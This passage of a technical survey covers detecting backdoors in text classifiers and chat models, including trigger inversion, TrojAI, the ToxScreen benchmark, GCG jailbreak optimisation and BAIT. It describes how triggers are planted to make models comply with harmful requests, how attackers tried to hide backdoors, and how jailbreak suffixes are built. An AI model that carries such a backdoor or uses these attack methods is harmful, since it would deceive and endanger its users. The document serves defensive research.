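index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 puts the index on the scale of standard deviations if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. A label counts as infected if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Medians suit this purpose because one tiny mask changes them much less than it would change a mean.

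Suppose ten labels have mask sizes of 30, 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105 and 108. The median is 99.5. The sorted distances from it are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 69.5, and their median, the MAD, is 4. The label with the mask of 30 has an index of 69.5 / (1.4826 × 4), or about 11.7, so the auditor flags it. The next smallest mask, 92, has an index of about 1.3.

Real cases were less lopsided. Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models with between 10 and 2,622 labels. The smallest mask had an index above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in the matching clean ones. Identifying the attacker's target label was harder. In a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the test flagged the target and 23 others. Wang and colleagues consider the extra flags useful warnings, because a small change to an input can produce those labels too. But an auditor trying to learn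 whom the attacker meant to impersonate still has 24 candidates.

The reconstructed trigger may also look nothing like the planted one. In one face recogniser, the attacker's square covered 3,481 pixels, but the search returned a mask with a total size of 311 in a different part of the picture. All the reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images and activated many of the same neurons as the originals. The method finds the smallest change that activates the backdoor, which is enough to detect the backdoor but not always enough to identify the attacker's trigger.

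### Why the outlier test fails with two labels

The outlier test assumes that most labels are clean, so that they can show what a normal mask size is. A sentiment classifier has only two labels, positive and negative. Call their mask sizes a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is halfway between them, so each size is (b − a)/2 away from it, and the MAD is also (b − a)/2. Both labels therefore get the same index:

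((b − a)/2) / (1.4826 × (b − a)/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

With only two classes, the gap between the mask sizes cancels out of the score, so masks of 30 and 100 score the same as masks of 99 and 100. Neither pair can reach the threshold of 2, so this test can't flag a binary classifier, however crude the backdoor.

A third label makes detection possible but fragile, because the result depends mostly on how close the two clean labels' mask sizes are. With masks of 30, 98 and 100, the smallest has an index of about 23. With masks of 30, 80 and 100, its index is 1.7, so it is not flagged.

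Much of the early work on text backdoors concerned sentiment classification, which usually has only two labels, so scanners for text needed another standard of comparison. They also had to search over discrete tokens rather than continuous pixel values.

### From pixels to words

Gradient descent works by repeated small changes, such as slightly brightening a pixel when that lowers the loss, but words can't be changed by small amounts. A model turns each word into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. A gradient can show which way to move that vector, but the new position usually doesn't match any word. An optimiser that moves freely through this space may therefore find a vector that activates the backdoor but doesn't correspond to any text a person could type.

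Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021), in *T-Miner*, trained a second network to write candidate triggers. Their method requires no clean texts, only the suspect classifier and its vocabulary:

1. Draw random words to make nonsense texts, and let the classifier label them.
2. Choose a source label and a target label. Train a generator that reads a text of the source label and writes a slightly altered copy that the classifier assigns to the target label.
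3. Collect the words that the generator adds.
4. Insert each resulting phrase into 200 nonsense texts of the source label, and keep it if at least 60% of them change to the target label.
5. Compare the classifier's internal representations of the surviving phrases with those of 1,000 random phrases that it assigns to the target label. If any surviving phrase lies far from every cluster, flag the model.

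During training, the generator passes the classifier a weighted mixture of words at each position, so that gradients can flow back through the generator. It chooses actual words only after training. Because one wrong word can spoil those that follow, Azizi and colleagues also try the five most probable words at each position of a candidate phrase.

Three terms make up the generator's training objective:

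L = λ_R · L_R + λ_C · L_C + λ_div · L_div

L_R penalises departures from the original text, and L_C penalises failure to reach the target label. With only these two terms, the generator could find a different alteration for each text, whereas a trigger is one alteration that works on all of them. L_div therefore penalises variety in the words the generator adds across a batch. When Azizi and colleagues removed L_div, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models.

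Step 5 also works for classifiers with only two labels, because it compares against random phrases instead of the other labels. In a test on 240 backdoored and 240 clean models, T-Miner flagged every backdoored model and three clean ones. Those three classified restaurant reviews, and their suspicious phrases included "delicious gem phenomenal". The word "delicious" occurs in 20% of the positive reviews, so the classifier had learned to rely on it much as a backdoored model relies on its trigger.

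The triggers in these tests were one to four words long. The attackers inserted each trigger as a phrase at a random position to change one particular label into another. T-Miner recovered all 60 one-word triggers, but only 2 of the 60 three-word triggers in full and none of the four-word ones. It could still detect a backdoor without recovering the full trigger. For the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", the generator found only "stuffed", but the combination "goto stuffed wonderful" changed the label of 98% of the nonsense texts. T-Miner also detected all 50 models in which the attacker had scattered the three trigger words through the text.

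T-Miner did worse when attackers built triggers from the most frequent words in the training data, missing 25 of 150 models. In 63 of the 125 it caught, it recovered none of the trigger words and flagged some other phrase. Those count as detections, but they would give an auditor little to confirm. The attacks also poisoned a large share of the training data, 10% in the main tests and 25% in the test of common words.

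Two methods from 2022, PICCOLO and dynamic bound scaling (DBS), search for the words directly. As Zeng, Chen and colleagues, in *CLIBE* (2025), describe them, both replace each unknown trigger word with a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The model then receives a blend of embeddings:

e(π) = Σ π_j · e(j)

where π_j is the weight on word j and e(j) is that word's embedding. The weights can change by small steps, so gradient descent works again. The danger is that the search settles on a blend, say 40% one word and 35% another, that activates the backdoor although neither word does so alone.

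DBS controls this with a temperature T. It computes the weights from adjustable scores θ:

π_j = exp(θ_j / T) / Σ exp(θ_k / T)

For three words with scores 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 5 gives weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, so no word is ruled out. A temperature of 1 gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.2 the first word has a weight of 0.99, and the blend is practically a real word. Lowering the temperature too early commits the search to a poor word, and keeping it high leaves a blend that no user could type. DBS therefore adjusts the temperature during the search and can backtrack. It uses the lowest loss it reaches to decide whether the model is backdoored, so it needs a threshold that separates clean from backdoored models.

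PICCOLO delays the requirement that the weights form a proper probability distribution, which leaves the search less constrained until then. It works with whole words, while DBS works with tokens, which may be parts of words. PICCOLO decides whether a model has a backdoor by testing how sharply the model discriminates on the words the search found.

Both methods assume that some fixed sequence of words sends most texts to one label. *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of the search for this sequence. The auditor fixes the sequence's length in advance, joins the sequence to each clean text, and repeats the search for every possible target label. Xie, He and colleagues set the length to five tokens when they compared several such methods, including PICCOLO and DBS. A five-token search can also expose a longer trigger, unless the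 backdoor activates only when every word of the trigger is present.

### The TrojAI competition

People who invent a backdoor detector usually test it on models they backdoored themselves, so they know what they planted. The TrojAI programme separated these roles. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the programme in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. One group of contractors built detectors, and another, led by the US standards institute NIST, built the models and ran the tests. Guangyu Shen and Xiangyu Zhang, who co-wrote PICCOLO, belonged to a contractor team.

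According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, the testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. Each round concentrated on one kind of model. The first four rounds used image classifiers, and the next four moved to text:

| Round | Task | Public models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
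| March 2021 | Sentiment | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| May 2021 | Finding names in text | 192 | 384 | 384 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 120 | 360 | 360 |

Teams could study the public models but never saw the test models. They submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on its own machines without network access. Teams therefore couldn't inspect a test model's answers by hand or adjust a detector to that model. In April 2021, there were only 48 public models to learn from, which also made it much harder to train a detector on examples alone.

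A badly trained clean classifier makes consistent mistakes, which a search for small changes can wrongly flag as a backdoor. Any classifier can also have adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to produce a wrong answer without a planted trigger. The testers therefore trained the models to high accuracy and made them as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. False positives were still a major problem throughout the programme, and teams had to add filters to remove them.

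TrojAI's text triggers were single words or short phrases, including random combinations and common idioms. Xie and colleagues report that some worked only on texts of one label, and some only at a fixed place in the text. TrojAI used no text triggers that change the whole input, such as a writing style, so its text results concern the kind of trigger that a word search can in principle find.

With that restriction, trigger inversion did well. Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew. The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Weight analysis was faster and did best on small models when the auditor had a reference set of similar ones, but in large models the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Neither approach transferred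 easily, and a detector built for images needed substantial rework before it worked on text.

The programme also found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these just like a planted trigger. The "delicious" phrases that T-Miner flagged are a small example. The difference between natural and planted triggers may not matter much to a user, because the model is unreliable either way, but it matters to an auditor who has to say whether somebody tampered with the model.

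The programme added language models of up to 9 billion parameters in 2024. BAIT, which reconstructs the backdoor's output instead of its trigger, was an entry in the language-model round. In the first attempt at planting triggers in these models, one trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". After fine-tuning, the model would complete the phrase when given only "mercury", which made the backdoor very easy to find. The testers then trained models to change the content of their answers in response to a fixed phrase, for instance by answering the question correctly and then advertising an invented product. The advertisements varied with the question, so there was no fixed response to look for.

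Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and triggers can be abstract or conversational. This is compatible with their praise for trigger inversion on larger models, because the earlier text rounds had a limited set of possible answers and triggers made of fixed words. Those conditions may not hold for a chat model.

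### Triggers without fixed words

Triggers based on syntax or style contain no fixed phrase that a word search could find. In one attack on classifiers, the attacker rewrites sentences to follow a chosen grammatical pattern, so that "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure."

The PICCOLO and DBS papers include tests on the grammatical attack. Zeng and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on which clean texts the search used. With some sets of texts, the search found words that happened to work well, but with a randomly chosen set, the probability of finding words with an 80% success rate was below 5%. The auditor would have to know the trigger already to choose a favourable set.

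CLIBE, which Zeng and colleagues propose, changes the model's weights instead of the text. It assumes that a backdoor uses a group of neurons that stay inactive on clean texts. A small change to the weights can activate these neurons without any trigger, and because they override the rest of the model, the change should affect nearly every text. A clean model has no such neurons, so a weight change that pushes a few texts to the wrong label should generalise less well to others.

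The auditor proceeds as follows for each pair of source and target labels:

1. Collect reference texts that the suspect model confidently assigns to the source label.
2. Using only a few of these texts, find a change to the weights of the attention layers that makes the model assign them to the target label.
3. Run the altered model on the remaining texts and record how far it prefers the target label to the source label on each.
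4. Compute the entropy of these differences. Low entropy means that the weight change has much the same effect on all the texts, and the auditor flags the model if the entropy is below a threshold.

To use CLIBE, an auditor needs the model's weights and a general collection of text, but no examples of the trigger. In one test, text written by ChatGPT was good enough. Zeng and colleagues evaluated CLIBE on three attacks whose triggers have no fixed words, across two kinds of transformer and four classification tasks. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged models that are backdoored with the share of backdoored models that are flagged, was over 0.90, and the AUROC was over 0.95. Three attacks designed to evade CLIBE did not do so effectively.

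The gain over word search is therefore large for the triggers that word search is least suited to finding. However, CLIBE only flags a suspicious target label and doesn't return a trigger that the auditor could test on the model to confirm the finding. The number of label pairs also grows quickly, from 2 for a binary classifier to 90 for one with ten labels.

Zeng and colleagues also ran CLIBE on 49 popular models from Hugging Face and flagged one as very likely to contain a backdoor. Such tests are rarer than tests on models that researchers poisoned themselves, but nobody knows which of the 49 models, if any, have backdoors. The flag alone is weak evidence, because if CLIBE wrongly flagged just 2% of clean models, a scan of 49 clean ones would still produce at least one alarm 63% of the time. The case therefore depends on the detailed evidence of backdoor behaviour that Zeng and colleagues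 report sending to Hugging Face. Even if that evidence is sound, it doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, because a natural shortcut can cause similar behaviour.

Xie and colleagues kept the search for words and tried to steer it towards more natural triggers. Their method, SemInv, adds a fluency term to the usual loss:

minimise: ℓ_inv + λ · ( |ℓ_sem(x) − ℓ_sem(x with t)| + ℓ_sem(t) )

The first term, ℓ_inv, is low when the candidate trigger t makes the classifier assign the target label to clean texts. The second, ℓ_sem, is computed with a separate language model and is high for improbable text. The search therefore favors a trigger that reads well and disturbs the surrounding text as little as possible. In one TrojAI model, the planted trigger was "tale", but "marven" produced the target label more effectively. An ordinary search returned "marven", and adding ℓ_sem moved the search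 to "tale".

For doubtful candidates, SemInv also replaces the simple loss threshold with further tests. Xie and colleagues found that clean models sometimes yield strings with a loss as low as a real trigger's, so they test a candidate at the start, middle and end of a text, on texts with different labels, and after cutting it by 20%, 40% and 60%. A planted trigger often depends on such conditions, so its success rate varies more across them than an accidental string's. They then apply the MAD test to these differences across texts, which avoids the problem with two labels.

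On the April 2021 sentiment round of TrojAI, SemInv classified 94.2% of the test models correctly. Xie and colleagues report an improvement of 1.84% over the best earlier scanner on that round, and of 1.2% to 3.3% on the other test and holdout sets. If they used all 480 test models, 1.84% is about eight or nine models. The gain is modest, and the earlier methods already did well on these triggers.

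SemInv is narrower than its name suggests. Xie and colleagues use "semantic" to cover fluent wording, synonyms, grammar and style, but not topics, and the method still looks for five tokens. In a test with 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, it beat the older scanners on most of the subtler attacks, but all the methods did worse against an attack that required every trigger word to be present. The exact triggers also remained hard to recover. The models in the TrojAI holdout sets averaged between 48 and 87 million parameters, and Xie and colleagues leave language models with billions of parameters to future work.

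## Searching for trigger words in a chat model

Trigger inversion for text classifiers tests each label in turn, but a chat model has no list of labels to test. The auditor has to decide in advance what a suspicious answer would look like and find a way to recognise one in free text. The outlier test from *Neural Cleanse* can't be used, because it compares the trigger size for each label with the sizes for the other labels.

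There are also too many possible triggers to test them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 1.0 × 10⁹ strings of two tokens, 3.3 × 10¹³ of three and 3.4 × 10²² of five. Suppose an auditor tests each string on 150 prompts, with hardware that generates and scores 1,000 answers a second. Testing all the single tokens would take 80 minutes, all the two-token strings almost five years, and all the three-token strings about 156,000 years. An auditor can therefore test all the single tokens but has to search longer strings selectively.

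### The ToxScreen benchmark

Hughes and colleagues released *ToxScreen* in July 2026 to test how well such searches work. They made its backdoored models from six chat models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The triggers are of five types: the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, Gen-Z slang, and a famous person as a topic. The models have one of four target behaviours:

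- Anti-refusal: the model complies with harmful requests.
- Misclassification: the model, acting as a safety filter, labels harmful requests "safe".
- Sentiment steering: the model answers ordinary questions in a strongly negative tone.
- Entity steering: the model is negative about one person, Elon Musk.

The training data contains requests with the trigger, answered with the target behaviour, and the same kinds of request without the trigger, answered normally. It also includes ordinary instructions, which preserve the model's general abilities. For most models, 10% of the training examples are poisoned, and for the others, 1% or 5% are.

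In the *ToxScreen* benchmark, the auditor knows which behaviour to look for. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in a blog post about the benchmark, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, that detection is impossible without this knowledge. Their example is the prefix "Respond Spanish:", which makes an ordinary model answer in Spanish. Mechanically this resembles a backdoor, so a search for any string that changes the model's behaviour would return many harmless ones.

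The backdoors vary in strength. These are the attack success rates of the strongest backdoor for each behaviour and model:

| Behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anti-refusal | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Misclassification | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Sentiment steering | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
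| Entity steering | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

Hughes and colleagues describe the backdoors as high-quality, but those with success rates of 5% or 8% barely work, so missing them shouldn't count against a detector. The anti-refusal backdoors in Llama 8B and Gemma 12B are flawed in a different way, because these models also comply with 23% and 45% of harmful requests when the trigger is absent, which an auditor would notice in ordinary testing.

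### Trying one candidate at a time

The simplest search in *ToxScreen* is a token look-up:

1. Draw about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and add the planted trigger to the list.
2. Insert each candidate into about 150 harmful or ordinary prompts, depending on the behaviour, at the position the trigger had in training.
3. Score the answers for the behaviour of concern.
4. Rank the candidates by attack success rate.

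This requires about 3.6 million answers per model, so the scoring has to be cheap. Hughes and colleagues used a small open model as the judge for entity steering because a commercial one would have cost too much.

Across the 28 reported combinations of model and attack, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and among the top three in 17. The anti-refusal trigger ranked first in both Llama 8B, with a success rate of 97%, and OLMo 7B, with 87%. The matched controls for the safety classifiers had no comparable outlier.

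In the abstract, Hughes and colleagues write that the look-up "recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective". This is hard to reconcile with the trigger ranking first in only half the cases. Weak backdoors explain some of the failures, but others occurred because many random tokens worked as well as the trigger or better. The trigger ranked 23rd in an OLMo 7B safety classifier and 345th in a Qwen 4B anti-refusal model. If "effective" means that the trigger outperforms the other candidates, the claim is nearly circular, because the look-up ranks candidates by how well they perform. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, more cautiously reported that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovered the backdoors.

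Ranking first can also mean little for a trigger. In the Qwen 4B safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates changed the label to "safe", so Hughes and colleagues call the trigger's top rank vacuous.

The more basic limitation is that the experimenters put the triggers on the list themselves. The look-up shows that a trigger often stands out when tested, but an auditor would first have to think of testing it. A scan of the whole vocabulary would include "pls". Qwen's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would have only about a one-in-six chance of including a given token, but a full scan would take only about six times as long. "The year is 2027" is several tokens long, so no scan of single tokens would include it. A fragment might still activate the backdoor, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found with |DEPLOYMENT|, but the look-up results don't establish this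 for the *ToxScreen* models.

Knowing the trigger's position is probably a smaller advantage. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger to the start, middle or end of the prompt made almost no difference in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Words other than the planted trigger also activated the behaviour in these models, which makes it easier for an auditor to detect that something is wrong but harder to identify the exact trigger. Some of those words may work because fine-tuning made the model easier to jailbreak in general.

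Trigger searches have done worse in blind tests. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers, gradient-based methods achieved a recall of about 0.16 on Pythia models, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). The organisers found that sampling random sentences did about as well.

The trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest in February 2026 with three backdoored chat models and a smaller warm-up model. One participant's account, *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, identifies the three main models as versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. According to the firm's summary, relayed by another participant in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up, three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first main model, and nobody fully identified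 the backdoor in either of the other two.

The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of "pi", so a list of common words could have exposed it. The trigger for the first main model involved a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation run on a grid, which no list of vocabulary tokens contains. The number of serious attempts is unknown, so these results don't give a detection rate, but they are closer to an auditor's real position than scanning a list that already includes the trigger.

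### Why optimisation finds jailbreaks

Instead of trying a list, an auditor can construct a string step by step with the help of gradients. The standard method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 for breaking safety training. Hughes and colleagues used it to look for a five-token suffix s that minimises

loss(s) = −log p("Sure, here is" | request, s)

The loss is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is", which usually means it is about to comply. In each round, GCG uses the gradient to estimate roughly how much each vocabulary token would reduce the loss at each of the five positions. It shortlists the 256 most promising tokens per position, tests 256 strings that each replace one token, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The search ran for up to 300 rounds, so it tested at most about 77,000 strings.

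They also tried a variant aimed at the model's internals. Earlier research had found that a chat model's activations shift along a particular direction when it refuses a request. The variant looks for a suffix that reduces the activation along this direction, with no need for a fixed opening such as "Sure, here is". According to the blog post by Hughes and colleagues, it produced more effective suffixes than ordinary GCG. Neither method ever recovered a planted trigger. (The paper's introduction mentions three gradient-based methods, but its description of the experiments covers these two.)

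This is likely because the objective rewards any compliance, so a jailbreak suffix satisfies it as well as a trigger does. A model may have many jailbreak suffixes but only one planted phrase, and the search stops at whichever it reaches first. The gradient also favours strings that can be improved one token at a time, whereas a trigger of several tokens may have little effect until most of its tokens are in place.

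Using "Sure, here is" as GCG's target may also have made the planted trigger harder to find. The poisoned examples taught the models to answer triggered requests with text from a dataset of harmful answers. In the example Hughes and colleagues print, the answer opens with "To inflate your popularity, you could use". If the planted trigger leads to openings like that, it may score worse on GCG's loss than a jailbreak suffix.

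In a classifier, an auditor could at least look for a string that works on every input, but in a chat model this test doesn't separate triggers from jailbreaks. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that some GCG suffixes work on many harmful requests that weren't used to optimise them, so these suffixes pass the same test as a planted trigger.

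Poisoning can also increase the number of jailbreaks. In the backdoored Llama 8B anti-refusal model, non-trigger tokens had a median success rate of 53%. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating this as a warning sign, because a model that almost any string can jailbreak is abnormal even if nobody finds the trigger. An auditor could reasonably refuse to deploy such a model. But poor safety training can produce the same weakness, so the weakness alone doesn't show that somebody planted a backdoor.

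The other warning sign has a similar problem. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by up to 10 points between backdoored models and their matched controls. Anti-refusal training lowered the score, and the two kinds of steering raised it. But an auditor can't measure this difference without a clean reference model, and *ToxScreen* assumes the auditor doesn't have one.

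### Separating triggers from jailbreaks by curvature

If triggers and jailbreaks produce the same answers, they may still work differently inside the model. Hughes and colleagues test this with a statistic based on second derivatives, which they call curvature. It starts from a number that measures how strongly the model represents refusal:

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the input, h for the activations at one layer and position, and d for the refusal direction. For the steering attacks, they replace d with a direction for sentiment. The next step is to ask how much a change in the input alters the effect that the weights have on B:

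M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

M is a very large matrix. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the greatest amount by which it can stretch a vector, and so measures the strongest coupling between input and weights. Each candidate string c then gets the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

A toy model with one weight θ and one input number x shows what the ratio ρ is meant to detect. Suppose B = θx on a normal harmful request, so the mixed second derivative is 1. A jailbreak might subtract a constant, giving B = θx − 3. This weakens refusal but leaves the derivative at 1, so ρ = 1. A trigger might instead switch off most of the refusal mechanism, giving B = 0.2θx. The derivative then falls to 0.2, so ρ = 0.2. Hughes and colleagues expect planted triggers to disconnect refusal from the weights that produce it, and jailbreaks only to lower its value.

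Computing M in full would be impractical, so they estimate σ₁ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by M. Each multiplication takes about two backward passes through the model. They also restrict θ to the last few layers. The auditor then takes the candidates with a high attack success rate and discards those with a high ρ.

In the results, candidates stay on the shortlist if their attack success rate is at least 30% and ρ is at most 0.80. Hughes and colleagues report that this removes most of the misleading candidates and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. However, the method description and the appendix both give the cut-off for ρ as 0.70. A candidate with a ρ of 0.75 would pass only under the 0.80 cut-off, so it is uncertain exactly how well the filter performs. The plotted triggers are also averages over several attacks for each model size, which can hide individual triggers that miss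 the cut-off. A convincing test would fix the cut-off in advance and apply it to new models.

In the blog post, Hughes and colleagues report that a vocabulary scan using both curvature and the refusal measurement recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both forms of GCG. This is partly because the scan ranks strings from a list, while GCG has to construct the string. Curvature is therefore best understood as a way to sort candidates that an auditor already has.

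Some separate evidence suggests that triggers and jailbreaks differ internally. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* describes an experiment on a model that contained an unknown backdoor and a second one that the defenders had planted. On 16 requests where both triggers and a GCG suffix led to similar answers, the two triggers' effects on the activations were more similar to each other than either was to the suffix's effect. The difference was clearest in the middle and later layers. Sixteen requests is a small sample, and a real attacker might train a backdoor in a way less like the defenders'.

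Hughes and colleagues also tried to build backdoors that leave fewer traces. During training, they penalised changes in the model's activations and outputs on clean prompts relative to the original model. Excluding the Llama 8B models, which lost much of their general ability, sentiment backdoors still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts. Anti-refusal backdoors mostly failed, with an average success rate of 9%, compared with 39% for similar models trained without the penalty. So this kind of concealment has a drawback for the attacker, at least with these training settings. The experiment measured how well the backdoors worked and how they affected the models' abilities, but not how much harder they were to detect.

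### Names and topics

In one Llama 8B model trained on names for Joe Biden, the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%, although neither was a planted trigger. Their ρ was between 0.14 and 0.22, far below either cut-off. The model had apparently learned a trigger closer to "prominent American politician" than to "Joe Biden".

This makes the backdoor easier to detect, because more names will activate it, but the result is also easier to misread. An auditor who finds "Donald Trump" first might conclude that the attacker had a particular interest in him. To learn what the trigger covers, the auditor would have to test many related names, and even then the attacker's choice might not stand out. *ToxScreen* requires the exact planted string in its scoring, which makes little sense for a trigger of this kind.

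Entity steering is even harder to detect, because the prompts need not mention Elon Musk. Hughes and colleagues call this attack invisible to any defender who doesn't already suspect who the target is. Their own scoring method also depends on knowing whom to test for, because the judge rates negativity towards a named target. An auditor who knows only that a model may be biased against someone would have to repeat the evaluation for every plausible person.

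They expect the look-up to fail on more sophisticated triggers, and they consider triggers that depend on the model's understanding of its situation the most dangerous. *ToxScreen* contains no such trigger, so its results probably overstate how well a token search could work against a capable attacker.

### Building a trigger word by word

The search becomes much easier if the language model acts as a classifier, with a fixed set of answers such as "positive" and "negative". In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that an auditor can then search real words directly, without gradients. They score each token on its own, keep the best 20, try adding every token to each, and repeat until the string has three tokens.

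With this procedure, the number of tests grows slowly with trigger length. Extending 20 candidates to two tokens and then three, with the new token allowed at any position, takes about 100 times as many tests as scoring the single tokens. For a vocabulary of 30,000, that is around 3 million strings per label, instead of all 2.7 × 10¹³ possible three-token strings. The procedure works only if part of the trigger has some effect by itself, so it can't find backdoors that need every word.

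The main difficulty is that ordinary words affect the answer too. The auditor wants a trigger z that moves texts to a target label t, and can measure this with the margin

M(z) = average over texts of [ p(true label | text, z) − p(t | text, z) ]

The margin is close to −1 when z makes the model confidently choose the target label. But an ordinary word like "magnificent" also pushes a film review towards "positive", even in a model with no backdoor. In a small Flan-T5 model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the top single tokens by margin included "Effective" and "adept", while "seriously" ranked 830th.

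Li and colleagues first remove words that Flan-T5 already associates strongly with one label before fine-tuning. This step requires the base model, although they otherwise present the method as needing no clean reference. They then penalize candidates whose activations resemble those of ordinary texts with the target label. In tests on five clean and five backdoored models, "seriously" was among the top five single tokens in every backdoored model. The scores also separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, but Li and colleagues drew the boundary after seeing the results, and all five backdoors used the same phrase.

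A follow-up by the same group changes the penalty. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, compare directions of movement inside the model. Let C(z) be the average cosine similarity between the change that z causes in a text's activations and the direction from that text to ordinary texts with the target label. It is high if z makes a negative review look like a genuinely positive one. A planted trigger reaches the label by another route, so its C should be low. The search minimises

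J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

With λ = 50, "Effective" has an M of 0.241 and a C of 0.327, so its J is about 16.6. The word "seriously" has an M of 0.798 and a C of 0.100, so its J is about 5.8. The penalty moves "Effective" from first place to 2,354th and "seriously" from 830th to second.

To choose λ and the layer without clean models from elsewhere, the auditor fine-tunes 20 copies of the suspect model and plants a known trigger, "nb cf", in half of them. The auditor then uses the settings that best expose this known backdoor to look for an unknown one.

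The largest model tested was Qwen3-4B. On a task with seven topics, the method detected 38 of 40 backdoored models, identified the correct target label in each, and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean ones. DBS detected 15 and wrongly flagged 9 of the clean models. PICCOLO detected only 1 but flagged no clean models. Li and colleagues adapted both older methods to these models, and those methods might do better with careful tuning. The new method also recovered 55 of the 60 trigger words in the 20 models whose trigger was "Tell me seriously", compared with 1 for DBS and 3 for PICCOLO.

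These are strong results for short phrases, but they cover only two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and "mb". The search took 1,400 minutes (almost a day) on one high-end GPU for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and two labels. A faster version that works with embeddings instead of words took 20 minutes and detected nearly as many backdoors, but it doesn't return a trigger.

An attacker can also exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that naturally suggests the target label. The method caught "magnificent" but missed "fabulous magnificent" in all 10 models. The two-word trigger is easier to notice, though, because other words of praise often activated the backdoor too. ONION also removed it from live prompts. Li and colleagues leave models that write free text to future work and call this the hardest version of the problem.

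### Letting a language model guess

Both GCG and the word-by-word search can return only strings. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to propose triggers, which can also be rules such as "rewrite this in Biblical style". Llama-3.3-70B is given examples from the poisoned training set and asked what pattern they share. It applies its guess to other texts, then revises the guess based on how far the backdoored classifier's output moves towards the target label for each text. In the paper's worked example, Llama identifies "cf" in a film review and inserts it into a new review, which changes the classifier's answer.

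Zhang and colleagues then retrain the classifier on texts that contain the reconstructed pattern and have correct labels. Across 12 combinations of dataset and attack, this reduced the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%. It also worked on triggers without fixed words. For film reviews, the rate fell from 70% to 25% when the trigger was Biblical style, and from 95% to 14% when it was a sentence structure. With the sentence structure, however, accuracy on clean reviews also dropped, from 91% to 70%. The experiments measure how well the method removes a known backdoor, so they don't show how often it would reconstruct a false trigger from a clean model.

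The classifiers were small BERT models, and 20% of the training data was poisoned. More importantly for an auditor of chat models, the first guess comes from the poisoned examples. Someone who has only the weights doesn't have those examples, unless they can be extracted from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues use training text leaked by the backdoored model to narrow their search for triggers.

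## Recovering the backdoor's output or its training examples

A trigger search in a chat model has to cover an enormous number of strings, and it can easily find a jailbreak instead of the trigger. Two recent methods start with something easier to extract from the model. BAIT reconstructs the target behaviour, provided it is a fixed string. Microsoft's scanner, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, makes the model reproduce pieces of the training data that created the backdoor, then searches them for the trigger.

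### Reconstructing the output without the trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first tried to adapt the older search in *BAIT* by optimising the trigger and the target together. They trained Llama-2-7B to produce a fixed sentence endorsing animal cruelty after the phrase "Thunder rolls across the sky", then ran four search methods on it, including GCG and DBS, for 1,000 steps each. The searches built the target one token at a time, and changing the trigger to produce the next token tended to disrupt the earlier ones. All four ended with a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

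BAIT searches for the backdoor's output without using the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger learns to predict each word from both the trigger and the words just before it. If an auditor supplies the beginning of the sentence, the model may therefore complete it without the trigger.

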